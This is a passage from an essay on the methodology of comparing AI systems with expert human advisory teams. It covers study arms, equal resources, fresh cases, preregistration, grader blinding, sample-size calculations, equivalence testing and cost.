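McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, is better evidence about the adoption of AI than about its judgement. In the survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, but that effect depends on how many employees use AI, what they use it for and what it costs. A company could save money by automating invoices without changing any important decisions, or make better decisions and see no extra profit because its competitors had improved too.

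Trading profits are more closely tied to judgement, because a trader makes money only when someone acts on a forecast. One start-up founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another said their system was beating the stock market by 25%. Both founders benefit from being believed, and founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it at a conference.

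Survivorship explains the second story better than the first. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000, and someone making fair bets would have at most about a one in 57,000 chance of that. If the story is true, the system probably had an advantage over other traders. A 25% lead over the stock market could much more easily be luck.

Even a real profit may come from something other than better judgement. An AI system can check hundreds of markets a week and bet before a wrong price corrects, which a careful human forecaster has no time to do. The gains are also hard to repeat. The first founder did not expect another such return, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and others with similar systems had begun competing for the rest.

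### What changes when the decision counts

Tests leave out some features of real work, including local knowledge. In the 2024 review of the Kenyan tool, invented information appeared in 3.4% of visits, most often because the model had misread an acronym or a drug name. A colleague from the same clinic would be much less likely to make that mistake. Real work can also favour the AI system. A company can connect it to ten years of contracts that no consultant would have time to read. The system can answer at three in the morning, when the alternative is one tired doctor rather than the full panel from the test.

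One costly mistake can cancel out the gains from a high win rate. Suppose an AI system's contract advice saves a company £2,000 more than its lawyers' advice on 199 contracts out of 200, but costs it £500,000 more on the other one. The system wins 99.5% of the comparisons, yet the company ends up £102,000 worse off than if it had followed its lawyers. At that rate, a test of 100 contracts would include no such mistake about 61% of the time. Human teams make disastrous mistakes too, and we would learn equally little about theirs from a test that small.

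Advice can also become wrong when many people act on it. If ten companies ask the same model which market to enter, they may all enter the same one and leave too few customers for each. A test that scores each answer separately can't detect this problem. Human advisers also follow fashions, but ten separate teams are likely to give more varied advice than ten copies of one model.

Accountability affects whether people use an AI system's advice. Someone who has to answer for a decision may check the system's reasoning more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment would. They may also reject good advice they couldn't defend if it went wrong, or accept bad advice because they can blame the system. Which of these happens probably depends as much on the employer's rules as on the model's quality.

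Finally, team decisions involve politics. A factory manager who helped choose a plan has a reason to make it work, and may neglect a better one that came from an AI system. On the other hand, a team may recommend an acquisition because the most senior executive on it has a bonus that depends on growth. An AI system has no bonus, but that executive may write its instructions and choose which documents it is given.

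## How to design a fair comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared an AI system working alone with an experienced professional team on advice that has no answer key, and let blind graders prefer either side. Such a study is feasible. For example, both sides could advise a manufacturer on whether to enter a foreign market by buying a local competitor, and how much to pay for it.

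### The claim and the arms

The researchers first write down the claim they want to test. For example, they might claim that a particular AI system, given the same documents and budget as a five-person advisory team, gives market-entry advice that independent experts prefer in more than half of cases. This claim specifies the opponent, the resources and the measure. A vaguer claim, such as "AI gives better strategic advice than people", would let the researchers choose all three after seeing the results.

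Researchers then choose the arms, which are the groups whose work the study compares. Testing the claim requires only two arms, a team of experts working together and an AI system given the same budget. Four more would help explain the result: experts working alone, the pooled answers of those same experts, teams that use AI, and a single run of the AI system.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
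|---|---|
| AI on the team's budget against a working team | Is the AI system better than a team? (main result) |
| AI on the team's budget against a single expert | Is it better than a typical professional? |
| AI on the team's budget against a pooled panel | Is it better than five separate judgements combined by a rule? |
| Working team against pooled panel | Do experts gain or lose by working together? |
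| Team with AI against team without | Does AI improve the team's advice? |
| Team with AI against AI on the team's budget | Do the people improve on the AI system's advice? |
| AI on the team's budget against one AI run | Does spending more on the AI side help? |

Strangers often fail to share what they know, so the researchers recruit teams that already work together. They randomly assign each team to work as usual, to work with AI, or to have every member advise alone. They treat the members who advise alone both as single experts and, by pooling their advice, as panels.

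A panel needs a rule for pooling its members' written advice. Each member fills in a form with the highest price the client should pay for the competitor, where zero means "stay out". The panel's answer is the median price, so it recommends staying out if at least three of its five members do. Memos can't be averaged, so the panel submits the one whose price is closest to the median, chosen at random if several are equally close.

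Six arms make 15 possible pairs. If all the arms were equally good and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 54%. Tests that share an arm are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which uncorrected tests of every pair produced unstable rankings. The study should therefore name one comparison as its main result and treat the others as supporting evidence.

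### What people were allowed to do

How people take a test can affect whether AI models beat them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same questions about images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, 13 models beat them. When people read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, only six models beat them.

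Few studies report such details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested, and only one stated a time limit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) summarises a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty. The Decoder reported on another review, which found that only 16% of benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

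*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, recommends reporting the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI system's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the whole standard and found that they included many details inconsistently and left a few out altogether. Most of this evidence comes from tests with right answers, so it doesn't show how often comparisons with expert teams would meet the standard.

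For the market-entry study, the researchers need advisers who have worked on acquisitions in the relevant industry. A banker who knows only shipping would be a weak opponent on batteries. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting scientific experiments, matched each expert's field to the questions for this reason. A CV can't show how well someone reasons, so Goldfarb and colleagues also give every candidate practice cases, some with agreed scores and some ambiguous. They assess how thoroughly the candidate reasons and do not require the answers to match their own.

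Advisers also need a reason to try hard. The organisers can pay them their normal fee, plus a bonus whenever graders prefer their advice. They should also give advisers time to prepare, because developers may have spent weeks adjusting the AI system. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of their human researchers for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the contest began.

Finally, the researchers have to check that the human-only teams didn't use AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites estimates that 5% to 35% of online survey participants use language models. Suppose the AI system beats memos written by people 60% of the time, but AI secretly wrote 20% of the human-only teams' memos, and those are as good as the system's own. Its measured win rate then falls to 58%. It would fall further if the teams had used a better system than the one being tested. A ban alone won't prevent this. *ABC-Bench*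 (2026), a test of biological skills, told its experts not to use AI, then checked screenshots of their work and compared their submissions with models' answers.

### Equal resources or normal working conditions

Equal resources can mean equal money, time or information. If five advisers spend four hours on a case at £100 an hour each, the team costs £2,000. If one run of the AI system costs £10, the same money buys 200 runs. The AI side could use them to research the market from several angles, have other models criticise the draft, and choose among competing plans. If both sides get equal time instead, the AI side might spend far less money than the experts, as it did in Jaffe and Sherburn's study.

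Equal resources are the right choice when the claim is about ability, because they separate judgement from other advantages. If the AI system reads 10,000 documents and the human team has only an afternoon, an AI win may show only that reading more helps. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and tools.

When a study is meant to show which adviser to hire, each side should work as it normally would, and the study should report cost and speed alongside quality. Clients choose between advisers with different resources. A consulting team might take three weeks and interview a competitor's former employees by telephone, while an AI system might finish in a few hours. If the study barred the team from making calls, or slowed the AI system to human reading speed, it would be testing services that clients aren't offered.

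Researchers shouldn't restrict only one side and then report a general victory. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) places medical diagnosis among the tasks on which AI has passed the expert baseline, but the fact that the experts were generalist physicians without access to search appears only in the note underneath.

A market-entry study with equal resources could give both sides the same company documents and let both send written questions to the client's managers, who would answer without knowing which side was asking. Jaffe and Sherburn took a similar precaution by not telling the AI coder that ran everyone's experiments whether it was working for a person or a model. The human advisers could still use what they know from past deals, because clients pay partly for that knowledge.

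### Fresh cases

The best cases are decisions that companies are facing now, because the outcomes can't be in any model's training data. Researchers who need past cases should use confidential ones that are more recent than the training data, and change the names. They can then ask both the model and the advisers to identify the company, and drop any case that either identifies. Web search can also reveal the outcome, since a recent news story may report that an acquisition failed. To prevent this, both sides can search a copy of the web saved on the date of the decision.

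If the researchers pick cases only from acquisitions that went ahead, they leave out the decisions where "stay out" was most obviously right. A better method is to list every market entry that the cooperating companies seriously considered over a year, including those they rejected, and draw cases from that list at random.

### One AI system, fixed in advance

Ali and colleagues treat the AI system under test as the model together with its settings, instructions, document search, tools, safeguards and any human reviewers, and they require a new evaluation if any of these changes. Researchers should record all of them with the test date, and run every case within a few days in case the provider updates the model. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of research that evaluates language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 18.4% of the full papers they could read gave the test date.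 Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% said whether reasoning was switched on.

Developers can fairly compare several versions of a system on practice cases before settling on one, but choosing the best version on the test itself inflates its score. If 20 versions are all exactly as good as the human teams and each goes through 100 independent comparisons, the highest win rate among them will be about 59% on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated the same effect on a public ranking of chatbots, where privately testing 20 versions and publishing the best raised the top score by about 50 points. On a standard Elo scale, a 50-point gain raises the predicted win rate in an even match from 50% to 57%.

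Statistical corrections can reduce the bias that comes from picking the version with the best score, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls the winner's curse. Running the chosen version on new cases is simpler and easier to trust. The same bias affects human scores, so a study that reports the best of three teams after seeing their scores should also allow the AI side three attempts.

A fair comparison should test reliability separately. Ali and colleagues cite agents that complete a task 60% of the time on one attempt but may complete it on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would be under 2%. Such agents must therefore be reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which a client would want to know before relying on them.

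### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before the study starts. The plan for the market-entry study should state the main comparison, the sample size, the rule for ties and the reasons for excluding a team or a case. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also asks researchers to disclose who controlled the design and whether a company whose product they are testing supported the work. Its 33 guidelines are for trials that give some people access to AI, so they apply most directly to the comparison between teams with and without AI. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

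The plan should also cover refusals. When two models refused one of the eight problems, Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data and checked that scoring every competitor on the other seven made little difference. That makes sense for measuring ability, but a refusal is useless to a client, so a study of which adviser to hire should count it as a loss.

Researchers can still change a preregistered plan if they report the change. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to use one model to read the papers in their audit, switched to another because of cost and coverage, and listed the switch so that readers can judge whether it might have affected the results.

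### Did the graders guess, and how bad were the mistakes?

The graders are experts who took no part in the contest. Three of them compare each pair of memos, which are in a common format. After giving a verdict, each grader says which memo they think the AI system wrote, or that they can't tell. Asking beforehand would encourage them to look for clues.

Graders can correctly guess which memo is the AI system's without recognising its style. If the system wins 60% of comparisons and every grader assumes that the better memo is the system's, 60% of their guesses will be right. Researchers can measure more directly how much beliefs about the source affect verdicts by showing the same pair to two groups of graders, labelling one memo as AI work for the first group and the other memo for the second, and comparing the groups' verdicts. They should tell the graders about the deception afterwards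 and exclude the verdicts on these pairs from the main result.

A win rate can hide rare but expensive errors, so the graders should also record the worst error in each memo. Before the study begins, people who run such companies should put a price on each type of error. Suppose a material error costs £20,000 and a severe one £1 million. In 450 memos from each side, the teams make 60 material errors and two severe ones, while the AI system makes 30 material errors and six severe ones. The AI system makes fewer errors, but they cost £6.6 million, compared with £3.2 million for the teams' errors.

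Those totals depend on eight severe errors, and a split of six to two could easily be chance. Even a system with no severe errors in 450 independent memos could be making one in every 150. The researchers can learn more by adding stress cases with a planted trap, such as a lawsuit mentioned in an appendix. They should report these cases separately because they don't represent normal work. In the arm where teams use AI, the researchers can plant errors in the AI system's drafts and count how many the people catch.

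Ali and colleagues base the amount of testing a system needs on the consequences of an error and the system's independence. They rate consequences from 1 (internal and reversible) to 4 (regulatory, customer or financial harm) and independence from 0 to 4, then average the two ratings and round up. An assistant that drafts market-entry memos for people to edit might rate 4 for consequences and 1 for independence. That puts it at level 3 of 4, which requires at least four attempts at each task.

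### How many cases and teams?

Suppose the graders would prefer the AI system's advice in 60% of the comparisons that aren't ties. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the 5% significance level, the study needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

decided comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The square roots are the standard deviations of a single result when the true win rate is 50% and 60%.

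This assumes that every comparison is independent, but a strong team will tend to do well on all its cases. If each team handles ten cases and its results correlate at 0.1, the requirement grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

so the study needs about 369 comparisons, or 37 teams. The 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot should check. At 0.3 the factor would be 3.7 and the study would need 72 teams.

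Cases need the same treatment. The figure of 37 teams assumes that no two teams get the same case, which would take 370 market-entry decisions. Reusing cases is more practical, but results on the same case also resemble each other. If the target's accounts hide a large debt that the AI system reliably finds, it will probably beat every team that gets that case. With five teams per case, and a correlation of 0.1 here too, the factor becomes

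1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.3

and the study needs about 447 comparisons. In round numbers, that is 45 teams and 90 cases.

Readers want to know whether the result would hold for other teams and cases, so the study has to sample both from larger populations. If every team worked on the same ten cases, adding teams would reduce the uncertainty about teams but not about cases. Even with thousands of teams, the study would have only about an even chance of detecting a 60% win rate. If a single team worked on hundreds of cases, the result might apply only to that team.

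A sample of teams also shows where the AI system ranks among them. In the data-science competition that *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes, the best AI-only entry ranked ninth among 29 teams.

A stricter significance level or noisy grading could increase the required sample sizes. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect, which would raise the requirement from 45 teams to 76. If graders agree with each other as often as those in OpenAI's GDPval did, a true 60% win rate will appear as about 58% when a majority of three graders decides each comparison. The starting figure then rises from 194 comparisons to about 280.

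### Better, not much worse, or about equal

Researchers have to decide in advance which of three claims they are testing, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two sides are equal. The first claim is superiority, meaning that the AI system is better. The second is non-inferiority, meaning that it is at most slightly worse, which may be enough if it is much cheaper. The third is equivalence, meaning that any difference, in either direction, is too small to matter.

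Tests of non-inferiority and equivalence need a margin, the largest difference the researchers are willing to ignore. The table uses a margin of ten percentage points, an 80% chance of success and the factor of 2.3 for repeated teams and cases.

| Claim | What the confidence interval for the win rate must show | Assumed true win rate | Comparisons if all were independent | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
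| Superiority | All of it above 50% | 60% | 194 | 45 |
| Non-inferiority | All of it above 40% | 50% | 155 | 36 |
| Equivalence | All of it between 40% and 60% | 50% | 215 | 50 |

A superiority test uses the usual 95% interval. The other two use a 90% interval, which for equivalence is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes this pair of tests as the standard method. Halving the margin to five points roughly quadruples the number of teams needed to test equivalence, to 197. Frequent ties are evidence that the two sides are equal, so an equivalence test should count each tie as half a win instead of discarding it.

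Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins afterwards, so it claims only to rule out large effects, not to show equivalence. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) bases its margin on how much human annotators differ from each other, which has the advantage of being a level of disagreement people already tolerate. But when experts disagree widely, the margin becomes so wide that a poor system can pass. For business advice, it makes more sense to ask clients how much quality they would give up for a lower cost, and to set a separate limit on severe errors.

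### Too expensive, and out of date on arrival?

Forty-five teams of five, each spending 40 hours at £100 an hour per person, would cost £900,000. Grading 450 pairs of memos three times, at 90 minutes per grading, would add about £200,000. Each additional human arm of the study would cost about as much as the first. The cost is a serious objection for a university department, but less so for a large company considering handing such decisions to an AI system.

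Running the study in stages can save much of the cost. Researchers first compare the AI system with single experts. If it clearly loses, they can stop, because a team is unlikely to be easier to beat. If it wins, they compare it with the same experts' pooled answers, which adds only the cost of grading. They pay for experts to work together in teams only if the AI system also roughly matches or beats the pooled answers.

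Researchers can also check the team results halfway through and stop early if the difference is already clear. Testing at the 5% level both times would raise the risk of finding a difference where none exists to about 8%. Requiring a p-value below 0.005 at the halfway point and below 0.048 at the end keeps that risk at 5%. If the AI system's true win rate is 70%, this rule would end the study early about 90% of the time. Studies that stop early tend to exaggerate the winner's lead, so the result would be good evidence of which side is better but weaker evidence of the size of its lead.

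The complaint about ageing is also well founded. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the typical paper tests a model that trails the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and that this lag is growing. They had to estimate most of the test dates. Among the papers that stated a date, the typical lag was about a third as large.

The human teams' work is the expensive part of a comparison, and it goes out of date more slowly than an AI model does. Researchers can keep the teams' memos, run each new AI system on the same cases, and pay only for the runs and new grading. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of this kind, and the solutions they describe include standard task libraries and versioned test infrastructure. An AI win is also likely to stay relevant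 longer than an AI loss, because later systems are usually better.

A stored human baseline becomes less reliable with reuse. Cases can leak into training data, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn don't release their problems. Goldfarb and colleagues also keep their test questions private, and aim to hold about 65% of them fixed and refresh the rest. Developers who repeatedly test against the same cases will also start to fit their systems to them. And if the original teams happened to be weak, every later comparison will understate human performance, however many AI systems the researchers test.

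Professionals also change how they work, as the argument over ForecastBench's 2024 superforecasters shows. The researchers could hire about ten new teams each year to redo some of the old cases, then have graders compare the new memos with the stored ones. Ten teams would be enough to detect only a large change. If the graders clearly prefer the new memos, the old baseline is too weak and the researchers should replace it.

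### Common faults and their remedies

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| One expert stands in for a team | Add a working-team arm, or limit the claim to single experts |
| Only one side loses its usual tools | Match resources, or let both sides work normally |
| Researchers pick the best AI version on the test cases | Pick it on practice cases, then test it on fresh ones |
| Advisers secretly use AI | Supervise the work or record screens |
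| Many teams share a handful of cases | Sample more cases, and allow for repeated cases and teams |
| A study finds no significant difference and reports a tie | Set a margin in advance and test for equivalence |
| Graders recognise the AI system's style | Use a common format, and measure the effect of labels |
| A high win rate hides rare disasters | Price errors in advance and add stress cases |
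| Readers can't tell which AI system took part | Publish the version, settings, tools and test date |
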